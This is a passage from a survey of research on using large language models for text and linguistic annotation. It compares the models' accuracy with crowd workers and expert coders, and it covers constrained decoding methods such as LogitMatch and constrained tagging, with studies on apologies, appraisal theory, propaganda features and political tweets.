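| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
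| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

People also agreed only moderately on these tasks. Seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 generated texts, with an average F1 of 0.44 and an average gamma of 0.40. The crowd workers agreed less closely. Claude, Gemini and o3-mini mostly reached or exceeded that level, but GPT-4o did not. On propaganda, the experts' gamma was 0.31 before they settled their differences, well above any model's. The paper's text gives 0.16 as the best model's gamma, but its detailed results include 0.20 for Gemini. Too few of the translations had two human annotators for a reliable comparison.

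On the generated texts, GPT-4o often marked the same passage as the crowd worker but gave it a different label. Its soft F1, which ignores categories, was 0.35, compared with a hard F1 of 0.21. On propaganda, its soft F1 was 0.17, three times its hard F1 but still low.

The number of spans explains part of this. The experts marked an average of 14.2 spans per news article, while GPT-4o marked 2.4, and its spans were more than twice as long. In the translations, GPT-4o instead marked too much. The translators found no errors in 66% of them, but GPT-4o left only 7% unmarked. So in at least 59% of the translations, GPT-4o reported an error where the translator found none.

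Kasner and colleagues also tried different prompts with the two open models, using 84 generated texts that they had annotated themselves. Without the detailed guidelines, F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Five worked examples helped Llama but made DeepSeek-R1 worse. Asking Llama to reason step by step cut its F1 to 0.09, because it often produced a reason not to count an error and then left it unmarked.

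### How annotators of similar quality can disagree

Low agreement with people suggests that the models were much worse than people. To check, Kasner and colleagues read a sample of the annotations and judged each one without knowing which model had produced it. They then judged a sample of the crowd workers' annotations by the same method:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
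|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, generated texts | 52 | 14 | 13 | 26 | 3 |
| Crowd workers, generated texts | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |
| Six models, propaganda | 55 | 6 | 14 | 31 | 2 |

Each row has 108 annotations. On the generated texts, 48% of the models' annotations and 45% of the crowd workers' were correct. But the models' correct annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 24% of their characters, or 51% if the category is ignored.

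Both results are possible because a text can contain more errors than any one annotator finds. Suppose that a text has eight real errors. A crowd worker marks eight spans, of which four are real errors and four are not, and so does a model. If each finds its four real errors independently of the other, they will have about two in common. The mistaken spans are unlikely to coincide. Two matches out of eight spans on each side give

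$$P = R = F_1 = \frac{2}{8} = 0.25$$

Both annotators are right half the time, but their agreement is only 0.25, in the same range as the models' scores on this task. Two such crowd workers would agree no better with each other. Even an annotator who marked all eight real errors and nothing else would match the crowd worker on only four, for an F1 of 0.5. When the reference labels are this incomplete and unreliable, a low F1 could mean that the annotator is poor or that a good annotator found other errors.

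Only 5 of GPT-4o's 18 sampled annotations on the generated texts were correct, compared with 12 of Gemini's and 10 of o3-mini's, so the similar error rates do not show that GPT-4o in particular was as good as a crowd worker. These samples are tiny and contain equal numbers from each category, so rare categories count for more than they would in ordinary use. Seven researchers shared the checking, with one judgment per annotation. They judged only marked spans, so the percentages do not measure missed errors.

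Better guidelines could fix some of the models' mistakes, such as calling rounded numbers misleading, flagging stray markup in news articles as propaganda, and labelling contradictions "incoherent". Other mistakes were misreadings, such as reporting that wind speeds were missing from data that contained them.

GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error with the explanation that it "aligns with the data". In the requested format, the reason came first, so GPT-4o presumably wrote this explanation before it quoted the span. The schema may be the cause, because once the model has begun an entry, it has to give a span and a category, even if the reason it has written is that nothing is wrong.

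The models were much cheaper. Kasner and colleagues estimate about $500 per 1,000 generated texts for crowd workers and $3.60 for o3-mini.

### LogitMatch

Constrained decoding can block tokens that would break a JSON format, and in 2026 two groups extended it to the content of a span. Semin and colleagues developed LogitMatch for the matching method. The model writes its JSON as usual until it reaches the field for the quoted text, where the software permits only tokens that can start a span in the input. In the Turing sentence, the model could begin with "London" but not with "Paris". After each token, the model can continue with whatever comes next in the input or close the quotation. Under this constraint, the model that wrote "Saint-Gaudens" had to write "Saint - Gaudens".

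They tested 11 variants of the three methods on four open models. The table has the results for the smallest, Qwen3-8B, as hard F1 in percent. In the pattern task, the model had to find word patterns in random sequences of about 100 words, where the same words could occur several times:

| Method | Names in 13 languages | Grammar errors by learners | Translation errors | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
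| Tagging | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Indexing | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Matching, with the number of the occurrence | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |

LogitMatch helped most with learners' grammar errors, where models tend to change the text they quote. On this task, Mistral Small's F1 rose from 15.5 to 23.0. Semin and colleagues also report an improvement on names, but only Gemma 4 31B gained, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.7 to 79.8. One possible reason is that an inexact quotation normally drops out of the results, whereas LogitMatch turns it into a passage from the source text, possibly the wrong one.

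LogitMatch does not help with repeated words, since both occurrences of "sorry" are valid quotations. Asking for the occurrence number as well raised F1 on the word patterns from 42.8 to 70.1. It made little difference for names and translation errors, because spans in ordinary text rarely repeat.

Semin and colleagues ran every configuration five times with different seeds. The standard deviation of F1 averaged less than one percentage point on each task, although the individual spans may have varied more.

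### Constrained tagging

Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, applied the same principle to tagging. As the model copies the text, a program tracks its position. At each step the model can only continue the copy or write a valid tag with a label from the list, and it cannot stop before the end of the text. The program records where each tag opened, so repeated words cause no ambiguity. Tags can also open or close inside a word, which is useful for translation errors, 22% of which start or end inside a word, typically at a wrong grammatical ending. Reasoning models can reason freely first, because the constraint applies only to the answer.

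Štulc and Drchal tested six open models on six data sets. Of 255,312 constrained outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input, all because the model never finished its reasoning or ran out of tokens. Without the constraint, 34.6% of the outputs altered the text. They also tested a matching method in which the model quotes some context with each span. This method lost 8.5% of its spans, and 22.4% on long legal passages, because the quoted context was not in the input.

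The constraint raised F1 considerably in some cases, for example from 36.3 to 50.7 for Gemma 4 31B on learners' grammar errors. But the size of this gain depends on the scoring. Štulc and Drchal discarded every span in an unconstrained output if the copy differed from the input at all. Semin and colleagues used the same model and essays, but when a tagged span was not at the expected position, their program looked for the nearest identical words, and unconstrained tagging reached an F1 of 52.9. Lenient matching can therefore raise F1 as much as the constraint does, although, unlike the constraint, it has to guess some positions.

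Constrained tagging was less accurate than quoting with context on four of the six data sets, and about equal on the other two. Its remaining errors were in the choice of spans and labels. It missed the fewest reference spans of the three methods on every data set, but it usually marked too many spans. Štulc and Drchal explain that a model copying a whole text has to decide at every candidate whether to open a tag. On names in news, 12.8% of its spans had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for quoting. On translations, it labelled 71.8% of the minor errors "major". Missing few spans but marking too many suits a project in which a person reviews the model's suggestions, because it is easier to reject a wrong span than to notice a missing one.

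### Why users of closed models cannot apply these methods

LogitMatch and constrained tagging both change the logits before the model chooses each token, so they have to run inside the software that generates the text. Researchers can do this with an open model on their own computers, but OpenAI generates the tokens on its own servers. Any log-probabilities the API returns arrive after the model has chosen its tokens, so researchers can't use them to block a token. Semin and colleagues could not run LogitMatch on GPT-5-mini for this reason, and the same restriction applied to GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

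OpenAI's own constrained decoding lets users specify a schema, but not require the text in a field to come from the input. For a very short text, a user could list every possible span as a permitted value. "Turing was born in London" has 15 spans of whole words, while a text of 914 words, the average length of the news articles in the propaganda task, has 418,155.

Users of closed models can still choose the method and check the output. In marking names, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 38.3 when it had to work out character positions itself, but 78.9 when the prompt gave the position of each word. Quoting scored 79.0 and tagging 74.3. On learners' grammar errors, tagging was best with 37.4, compared with 27.1 for given positions and 22.4 for quoting, so a team needs to compare the methods on its own material. For tagging, a short program can then remove the tags and compare the remaining text with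 the input. For quoting, it can search the input for each quotation and count how many are absent or occur more than once.

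## Case studies of expert linguistic annotation

An annotation in the correct format is useful only if the model has chosen the right words and label. Linguists have tested GPT-4 and later models on categories from linguistic theory, which people normally need training to apply. The results range from nearly perfect to unusable, sometimes within the same study.

### The parts of an apology

Yu and colleagues first compared two chatbots on 50 extracts. GPT-4, accessed through Bing, tagged 42 of them without error, and GPT-3.5 tagged 25. They then had GPT-4 tag 1,000 extracts, sent one at a time because it made more mistakes when a message contained several. A human coder practised on three sets of 100, making no errors in the third, and then tagged the same 1,000 extracts in about four hours.

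GPT-4 tagged 92.7% of the extracts without error, and the coder 95.4%. The results for each label were as follows, with F1 in percent:

| Label | Cases | GPT-4: missed / wrongly added | Coder: missed / wrongly added | F1, GPT-4 | F1, coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 98 | 28 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| APOLOGISING | about 1,100 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| REASON | 121 | 13 / 6 | 17 / 8 | 91.9 | 89.3 |
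| APOLOGISER | 164 | 0 / 16 | 2 / 0 | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| APOLOGISEE | 42 | 7 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| INTENSIFIER | 44 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 96.5 | 98.9 |

The near-perfect score for APOLOGISING required no linguistic skill. Every extract contained "sorry", and the score excluded the 98 extracts without an apology. In the rest, every "sorry" counted as the word that performs the apology, so a search-and-replace command that tagged each "sorry" would have scored 100%.

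APOLOGISER was also easy to find, because it is usually the word "I". GPT-4 found all 164 cases but also tagged 16 pronouns that did not belong to the apology, as in "sorry I'm not saying the same thing", a mistake the coder never made.

GPT-4 did worst at recognising that an extract contained no apology. In 20 of the 28 cases it missed, the speaker was reporting someone's apology, as in "he said I'm sorry I'm going to have to cut you off". Yu and colleagues suspect that the prompt did not exclude reported apologies clearly enough. In fact, one of its ten worked examples tags as an apology a speaker's report that some people tend to say "oh, I'm terribly sorry, we can only do this against payment". If correcting that example had prevented all 20 errors, GPT-4 would have recognised 90 of the 98 extracts without an apology, three more than the human coder, and its overall accuracy would have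 been 94.7%.

GPT-4's lead on REASON is the most striking result, because a reason can take almost any form, but it amounts to only four cases out of 121. The most favourable possibility for GPT-4 is that the coder missed every reason that GPT-4 missed and four more. Even then, a split as uneven as four to nil would occur one time in eight if the two were equally good. The coder's lead of 27 on whole extracts is less likely to be due to chance. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, however much their errors overlapped.

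The overall score also varied with the sample. The same prompt scored 98% on the last 100 extracts used to develop it, 84% on the 50 in the chatbot comparison and 92.7% on the 1,000. Either small sample alone would have given quite a different impression of GPT-4.

### Evaluative language in whole talks

Imamović, Deilen and colleagues (2024) set ChatGPT a harder task in *Using ChatGPT for Annotation of Attitude within the Appraisal Theory*. It had to find every explicit expression of attitude in 11 TED talks (25,117 words) and classify it by appraisal theory, a framework for describing how speakers evaluate things. Affect covers emotions ("hate"), Judgement covers evaluations of people's behaviour ("immoral"), and Appreciation covers evaluations of things ("bad" in "really bad meetings"). These divide into 13 categories and then into more than 20. Unhappiness, for example, is a kind of Affect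 and divides into misery and antipathy. The prompt named the categories but did not define them or give examples.

The title refers only to "ChatGPT". A footnote identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, on the grounds that this was the latest version when the study took place in November 2023. The paper gives no dated model name, so the version is inferred from the study's date. The team used the chat website with its default settings, which they report as a temperature of 1.

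A linguist trained in appraisal theory checked the output. Of the 381 expressions ChatGPT listed, 360 were evaluative, a precision of 94.5%. But in the five talks the linguist searched for missed expressions, ChatGPT had found 177 and missed 485, a recall of 26.7%. Together, the precision and recall give an F1 of only about 0.42.

Much of the problem was the length of the talks. ChatGPT returned 26 expressions from a talk of 4,501 words and 30 from one of 1,010 words, so it may have been keeping its lists to about 30 items regardless of length. When Imamović and colleagues split each of the five talks into three parts, the total returned rose to 436. They did not report how many of these were correct, but even if all of them were, recall would have been about 66%.

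The lists also varied between runs. With the same prompt, two runs returned 48 and 20 expressions from the talk on art, and 26 and 50 from the one on politics. At least 15 of the listed expressions did not occur in the talks. For instance, ChatGPT listed "unequal" for a passage about "wealth disparity". This may be a reasonable paraphrase of the speaker's attitude, but a linguist studying the speaker's words cannot use it.

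The linguist chose categories for the 360 valid expressions without using ChatGPT's. Weighted kappa between the two was 0.52 for the three main categories, 0.39 for the middle level and 0.34 for the finest, but the categories have no order and the paper does not give the weights. The raw count is easier to interpret. At the finest level, 133 of the 381 labels (35%) matched.

ChatGPT overused the Affect label, choosing it 160 times to the linguist's 95. It labelled "caring" in "a caring doctor" as trust, an emotion, while the linguist took it as a moral judgement of the doctor. Although the word suggests a feeling, the speaker is using it to praise the doctor's conduct.

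People also find the finer categories harder. Imamović and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Read, Hope and Carroll, in which agreement between human annotators of book reviews fell from an F1 of 0.70 at the most general level to 0.40 at the finest. The texts and the measure differ, so the figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's. But two linguists would probably also have disagreed on some of the 65% of labels that did not match.

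### Rhetorical features in propaganda

*GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features*, by Hamilton, Longo and Božić (2024) in Dublin, compares GPT-4 with several linguists on the same sentences. The team wanted to describe the grammar and word choice of propaganda techniques, which other researchers had marked as spans. They took 22 features from a handbook of rhetorical style, each with between 3 and 14 values. Aspect, for instance, can be simple ("Rover ate a bone"), perfect ("Rover has eaten a bone"), progressive or perfect progressive. Tropes include hyperbole, as in "I'm so hungry I could eat a horse".

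In a study by Hamilton and colleagues, three annotators with a background in linguistics labelled 350 sentences from news articles. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same definitions and examples and ran it three times on each combination of sentence and feature. They do not specify a dated version of the model. They counted GPT-4's answers as consistent only if all three runs listed exactly the same values.

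To measure accuracy, they took up to 30 sentences per feature on which all three linguists had agreed, and worked out the correct answers themselves. Six of the features show how little consistency and accuracy had to do with each other:

| Feature | Three linguists agreed | Three GPT-4 runs agreed | GPT-4's accuracy | Linguists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 9% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
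| Phrases built on nouns | 24% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Aspect | 32% | 98% | 46% | 94% |
| Tropes | 7% | 85% | 31% | 70% |
| New words | 9% | 87% | 8% | 84% |
| Language varieties | 13% | 6% | 54% | 74% |

GPT-4's consistency and accuracy correlate at only about 0.29 across the 18 features that have figures for both. For new words, GPT-4 usually gave the same answer three times, and that answer was nearly always wrong. Taking the majority of three runs therefore did not improve accuracy.

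Across all features, the linguists were right 83% of the time and GPT-4 56%. The comparison favours the linguists because it includes only sentences on which they were unanimous. They were unanimous on 85% of sentences for mood, but on less than half for every other feature. A single linguist would probably be right less than 83% of the time on sentences not selected for unanimity.

The design may also have helped GPT-4 because the annotation program included a GPT-4 assistant, which the annotators could consult as long as they checked its suggestions. If all three accepted the same suggestion, their agreement would come partly from GPT-4. This might also help explain why the three linguists were wrong 17% of the time even when they were unanimous, though a difficult codebook could have the same effect.

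### One verb in two centuries of English

Two linguists used several models on a narrower problem, separating evaluative uses of the verb "consider", as in "They consider him intelligent", from other uses, as in "Please consider all options". The evaluative use comes in three forms: "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" and "consider him as intelligent". Dictionaries suggest that the form with "as" is dying out. To check this, a researcher first has to find the evaluative uses, but the verb occurs 18 million times in one web corpus, and only 11.5% of a random sample of 200 occurrences were evaluative.

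In November 2024, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025, *Large corpora and large language models*) used the chat interface of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to train it to label sentences. They gave it about 500 labelled sentences, then corrected its answers on further batches. In its first test without correction, on 100 unseen sentences, it was 67% accurate. After more rounds of feedback, it reached 93% on a final set of 102.

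The published precision and recall imply that 39 of the 102 sentences were evaluative, and that Claude 3.5 found 37 of them and wrongly added five. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the two linguists gave it the same training transcript and test. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 92%, but most of its errors were missed evaluative sentences. It found 33, missed six and wrongly added two. Claude 3.5 therefore labelled 42 sentences as evaluative and Claude 3.7 labelled 35, despite their similar accuracy.

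The test set was also easier than the web corpus in one respect, because 38% of its sentences were evaluative. Claude 3.5 found 94.9% of the evaluative sentences and wrongly accepted 7.9% of the others. If these rates also held in the web corpus, the precision there would be

$$\frac{0.949 \times 0.115}{0.949 \times 0.115 + 0.079 \times 0.885} \approx 0.61$$

About two in five of the "evaluative" uses would be something else, compared with one in eight in the test.

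In the later study, *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) dropped the training conversation. They wrote a long prompt for each of two steps and sent it to GPT-5 through the API with 100 lines at a time. The first prompt included an insertion test, which classes a use as evaluative if "to be" or "as" fits after the object without changing the meaning. By this test, "I consider him my best friend" is evaluative and "They considered the proposal" is not. The prompt also covered cases that had caused errors in earlier trials, such as "Historically considered, the treaty was a turning point".

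GPT-5 first classified all 99,406 examples of the verb in a corpus of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s. It then sorted by form the 44,527 it had labelled evaluative. The two steps took 58.6 hours and cost about $104. Doing the work by hand would have taken an estimated 400 hours.

In a check of 1,454 lines from the first step, GPT-5 had wrongly accepted 11 and missed three, an accuracy of 99.0%. With these error rates, precision at 11.5% prevalence would be about 91%. The second step was 99.2% accurate on 1,428 lines:

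| Correct label | Lines checked | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 1,062 | 1,060 |
| "to be" | 111 | 110 |
| "as" | 246 | 246 |
| Not evaluative | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the 12 errors came from the first step, which had let through lines that were not evaluative. The second prompt offered no label for such lines, so GPT-5 could not have labelled them correctly. Correcting all 12 errors would change each form's share of the sample by at most 0.11 percentage points, far too little to affect the historical finding that "as" has declined sharply while "to be" has grown to about 15–18% in academic prose.

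GPT-5 labelled each line once, at the default temperature, so the study did not measure repeatability. However, its accuracy limits how much repeated runs could vary, since two runs that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of the lines.

The model, the prompt and the corpus all changed between the two studies, so the rise from 93% to 99% has no single explanation. The change of model probably contributed, since GPT-5 did substantially better than both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in preliminary tests on the same tasks.

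### Kinds of pragmatic error

*PragReST* applied a model to less settled categories. The paper mainly presents a method for training models to infer what speakers mean, but the team had to classify errors to find out which ones the method reduced. In one test question, Mary says of her new home, "This town is a chimney", meaning that it is dirty. A model that interprets this as being about actual chimneys shows "literal bias". Other labels cover missing a speaker's intention, inferring more than the text supports, misjudging how two events connect and misreading a joke or metaphor. An error can have several labels.

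In the team's check on 40 errors, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the three human annotators more closely than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 did, possibly because it had proposed the categories itself after reading batches of errors. This may have given it an advantage in applying them.

Kappa between GPT-4.1-mini and the human annotators was 0.61 when the team pooled all the decisions, but 0.50 when they averaged the separate kappas for each category, so agreement must have been well below 0.61 in some categories. With 40 errors and five labels, a rare category may have only a few positive cases, and changing a couple of labels could change its kappa substantially.

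### Why some categories went better than others

Yu and colleagues attribute their results to form, since GPT-4 did well on categories with conventional wording and less well on those that can take many forms. The "consider" study fits this explanation, since GPT-5 made no mistakes on the form with "as". But surface cues can be unreliable. GPT-4 tagged too many pronouns because "I" often follows "sorry" without being part of the apology. GPT-4 also scored 46% on aspect, even though aspect shows in the form of the verb. A sentence with several verbs can require several aspect values, which may have made the task harder than the definitions suggest.

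In the apology study, a single bad example in the guidelines probably caused a large share of the errors. But the wording of guidelines does not explain all errors. In the propaganda study, GPT-4 had the same definitions as the linguists, but it sometimes replaced a definition with a broader one of its own or applied the definition of a neighbouring value. It also gave labels where none applied.

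Hamilton and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking about one value at a time. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 8% to 40% on new words and from 20% to 53% on verb choices, but it fell from 40% to 20% on predication. Overall accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. The insertion test for "consider" worked much better, perhaps because it replaces a definition with an operation that either succeeds or fails, but many categories in pragmatics have no such test.

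A label's rarity does not explain how accurately the models applied it. INTENSIFIER and APOLOGISEE were the rarest labels in the apology study, with 44 and 42 cases, and GPT-4 did better on both than on the 98 extracts without an apology. GPT-5 also handled "to be" well, although it was the least common of the three forms. Rarity does increase the share of false positives among the cases a model labels, as in the calculation for the web corpus, and it leaves researchers with too few cases to measure recall precisely.

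In *Can GPT-4 Learn to Analyse Moves in Research Article Abstracts?* (2024), Danni Yu, Marina Bondi and Ken Hyland directly tested how the number of examples in a prompt affects GPT-4's labelling of rhetorical moves, which are steps in a text such as stating a purpose or reporting a result. GPT-4 labelled the moves in abstracts from four applied linguistics journals. Two assessors judged the output, and a third resolved their disagreements. A prompt with eight examples worked better than one with two. It helped GPT-4 to recognise sentences that contain more than one move, and to rely less on a sentence's position in the abstract. The additional examples illustrated these difficult cases, so the choice of examples may have mattered as much as their number.

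Other results suggest that more examples alone are not enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% after being given about 600 labelled or corrected sentences, whereas GPT-5 scored 99% with only the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning seems to need more examples. Hamilton and colleagues got poor results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on two carefully checked examples per value and then on 50. Using about 300 per value, labelled by a majority of the linguists and with some errors, brought it to 53%, close to GPT-4's score.

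The amount of text in one request may matter more than any of these. Yu and colleagues had to submit extracts one at a time, and ChatGPT stopped at about 30 expressions however long the talk was. Even GPT-5 became less accurate after about the hundredth line when Morin and Marttinen Larsson tried batches of 200. Researchers can easily test for this by labelling the same items in batches of different sizes and checking whether errors cluster towards the end.

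### What a single coder cannot settle

The coder in the apology study had practised until the assessor, who also judged the final tags, found no mistakes. The coder's score of 95.4% therefore partly reflects how well the coder had learned the assessor's readings. A second assessor might have disagreed about whether "I'm just trying to make it nice for you" gives a reason for the apology. The study has no measure of agreement between assessors, so we don't know how often such disagreements would occur.

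As with Hou's two students, the choice of human annotator can affect how well the model appears to agree with people. In *PragReST*, GPT-4.1-mini's kappa was 0.56 with one annotator, 0.57 with another and 0.71 with the third, while the human annotators averaged 0.63 with one another. When there is only one linguist, as in the study of TED talks, we can't tell whether a disagreement is the model's error, the linguist's error or a case the theory does not settle.

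The large "consider" study also reports no second opinion on the labels used to check GPT-5, although its categories are clearer. Morin and Marttinen Larsson both judged 300 lines, but only on whether each line contained enough context. They agreed that 294 did and disagreed on the other six, so they never agreed that a line was too short.

A validation sample that is large overall can also be too small to measure error rates within subgroups. Morin and Marttinen Larsson drew their validation lines from every combination of decade and genre, about 85 groups, and found no concentration of errors in any period. But 12 or 14 errors are too few to reveal a concentration unless it is extreme. For the forms of "consider" in film and television, they checked 48 lines and found one error, so the true error rate there could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%.

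## Comparisons with crowd workers and trained coders

The studies of linguistic categories compared GPT-4 with one or a few experts. Social scientists have run larger comparisons because they often need labels for thousands of texts. They usually train research assistants or pay crowd workers, who do small tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

### Gilardi and the older ChatGPT

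Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) set the pattern for later studies. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT before GPT-4, on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. The tasks were to judge whether a text was relevant, what position it took on a US internet law, which of six topics it covered, whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy frames it used. ChatGPT, the crowd workers and trained political science students received the same instructions.

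ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Accuracy here means agreement with students' labels, counting only texts that two students had labelled the same way. This measure treats the students' labels as correct, so ChatGPT could not have scored higher than the students. Leaving out the texts they disagreed about also removed many of the hard cases.

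The study also reports that ChatGPT had higher "intercoder agreement" than either group of people. Two crowd workers agreed on about 56% of the texts and two students on 79%, while ChatGPT's figure was 91% at temperature 1 and 97% at 0.2. But, as in Wulcan and colleagues' comparison, the model's figures come from two runs of one system, so they measure repeatability. If two students each label 90% of the texts correctly in a two-label task and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that also labels 90% correctly, but makes the same mistakes on every run, will have 100% agreement between runs.

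### Political tweets with a known answer

*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) needed no human reference labels because the task was to identify a US senator's party from a tweet, and each senator's party is on record. The sample was 500 tweets posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half by Democrats and half by Republicans. GPT-4 labelled each tweet from its text alone, five times at each of two temperatures. Ten crowd workers labelled each tweet, and two political scientists, neither a specialist in US politics, labelled all 500.

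GPT-4 was more accurate than any individual person and than the crowd's most common answer, which was more accurate than either political scientist. Some tweets required background knowledge. One praised an unnamed woman who "could soon serve on the highest court in the land". GPT-4 identified this as a reference to Amy Coney Barrett's nomination and answered "Republican", as did seven of the ten workers.

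Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, extended the test to politicians in 11 countries. The gpt-4-0314 snapshot reached an accuracy of 93.4% on the US tweets and was less accurate for the other countries. In every country it still beat a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 messages from each party. The paper's "inter-coder reliability" of 0.982 again measures GPT-4's agreement with itself.

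GPT-4's answers were scored against each senator's actual party, so its lead cannot come from imitating the mistakes of human coders. But the task differs from most annotation, in which coders use a codebook to judge what a text expresses and often have no outside record to check their judgments against. Here, even a tweet mourning a friend has a correct answer, the senator's party, whether or not anything in the text indicates it.

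GPT-4 might also have seen some of the tweets during training, together with their authors' names. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to several such comparisons in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. In a supplement to his 2024 paper, Törnberg ran a similar analysis on randomly selected users, whose affiliation was not public.

Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024), in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, compared GPT-4's labels with those of experts on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. GPT-4 judged whether each text was political, how negative it was, its sentiment and its ideology. It matched the experts on up to 95% of the texts. Accuracy was lower for the longer news articles and very slightly lower for languages other than English.

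In a hybrid method, GPT-4 labels each text several times and an expert decides the cases where the runs differ. This raised accuracy in testing, but like the consistency score, it can't catch a text that GPT-4 mislabels the same way every time, because the expert never sees that text.

### GPT-4 against a full crowdsourcing pipeline

He et al. also object that most comparisons test crowd workers under unrealistic conditions. Experienced requesters post work in batches, remove careless workers between batches and combine many labels per item. Gilardi et al. collected two labels per text and did not combine them. Törnberg rejected workers whose accuracy was no better than chance, which a requester can do only if they already have the answers.

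He and colleagues built a full pipeline in which 415 MTurk workers, over four batches, labelled 3,177 sentence segments from 200 biomedical abstracts. The workers used the CODA-19 categories (background, purpose, method, finding and other). The abstracts dated from 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended. Workers gave each segment 20 labels through a basic interface and 20 through a more advanced one. A biomedical expert supplied the reference labels.

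The method of combining labels made a large difference. A majority vote gives every worker equal weight, although most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time. The one-coin Dawid–Skene method estimates a single accuracy *p* for each worker. It starts with provisional labels, checks how often each worker agrees with them, recalculates the labels with more weight on the accurate workers, and repeats. If there are *K* labels and a worker's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the worker's vote has the weight

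$$w = \ln\frac{p\,(K-1)}{1-p}$$

With five labels, a worker who is right 85% of the time has a weight of 3.12. A worker who is right 30% of the time has 0.54, and one who guesses at random has 0. The accurate worker therefore outvotes five of the poor ones, whose combined weight is 2.69.

The following results are for the advanced interface:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All workers, majority vote | 44.2% |
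| All workers, one-coin method | 51.7% |
| Workers left after exclusions, one-coin method | 81.5% |
| GPT-4, majority of five runs at temperature 0.2 | 83.6% |
| Computer science PhD student who knew the scheme | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and the remaining workers, one-coin method | 87.5% |

GPT-4 was only slightly better than the best crowd pipeline, but it cost $122, compared with $4,508 for MTurk. It also scored within about two points of a careful human who was not a biomedical expert.

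The combined labels were better than either source because the workers and GPT-4 made different mistakes. The workers recognised 85% of the findings and GPT-4 78%, while GPT-4 did better on the other four categories. But only two of the eight combining methods improved on GPT-4 alone, and only with the advanced interface. When GPT-4's label counted as one more vote in a majority vote, accuracy fell to 58.3%. He and colleagues needed the expert's labels to discover which combination worked, and a team without such labels could easily have chosen one that was less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

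One of the researchers also read 200 segments on which GPT-4's label differed from the expert's. In 41% of them the text was ambiguous between two categories, and in 26.5% the right label depended on the surrounding sentences.

### Objections in online comments

GPT-4 did much worse at classifying how people object to comments online. In *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2026) used 560 comments from YouTube and Twitter and seven tactics, including attacking the person ("ad hominem"), attacking what the person wrote ("content threat") and telling someone to leave ("space control"). They tried four prompts at temperature 0.2. With the first three, GPT-4 had to choose one tactic per comment, and with the fourth it had to judge each tactic separately.

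Results for content threats depended heavily on the prompt. Of the 87 comments that human annotators put in this category, GPT-4 found 7 with the second prompt and 64 with the fourth. The published precision implies that it applied the label to 11 comments with the second prompt and to about 372 with the fourth, two thirds of the material.

Many errors came from confusing attacks on a person with attacks on the content of a comment. GPT-4 labelled "How much more dimwitted can you get?" a content threat, although it insulted a Trump supporter. GPT-4 also missed the coded insult to Joe Biden in the slogan "Let's go Brandon". Its explanation was that the comment seemed to be cheering for someone named Brandon.

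Part of the problem may be the design. The counts for the seven tactics add up to 647, so some comments apparently had more than one tactic, and GPT-4 cannot label them all when the prompt allows only one answer per comment.

Green and colleagues compare GPT-4's F1 with Krippendorff's alpha for trained MTurk workers, but the two are on different scales, so a higher F1 does not show that GPT-4 did better. For ad hominem attacks, GPT-4's F1 with the fourth prompt was 0.74 and the workers' alpha was 0.65. Because nearly half of the comments were ad hominem attacks, a program that gave every comment that label would have an F1 of 0.65 and a kappa of 0. GPT-4's kappa with the reference labels, estimated from the published figures, was only about 0.47.

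With the first three prompts, the newer GPT-4o often scored about as well as GPT-4 or better. With the fourth, it correctly identified no physical threats, and its F1 for attacks on someone's logic was 0.014. Scores that low could come from a problem in parsing the model's answers as easily as from poor classification.

### Twenty-seven tasks from non-public data

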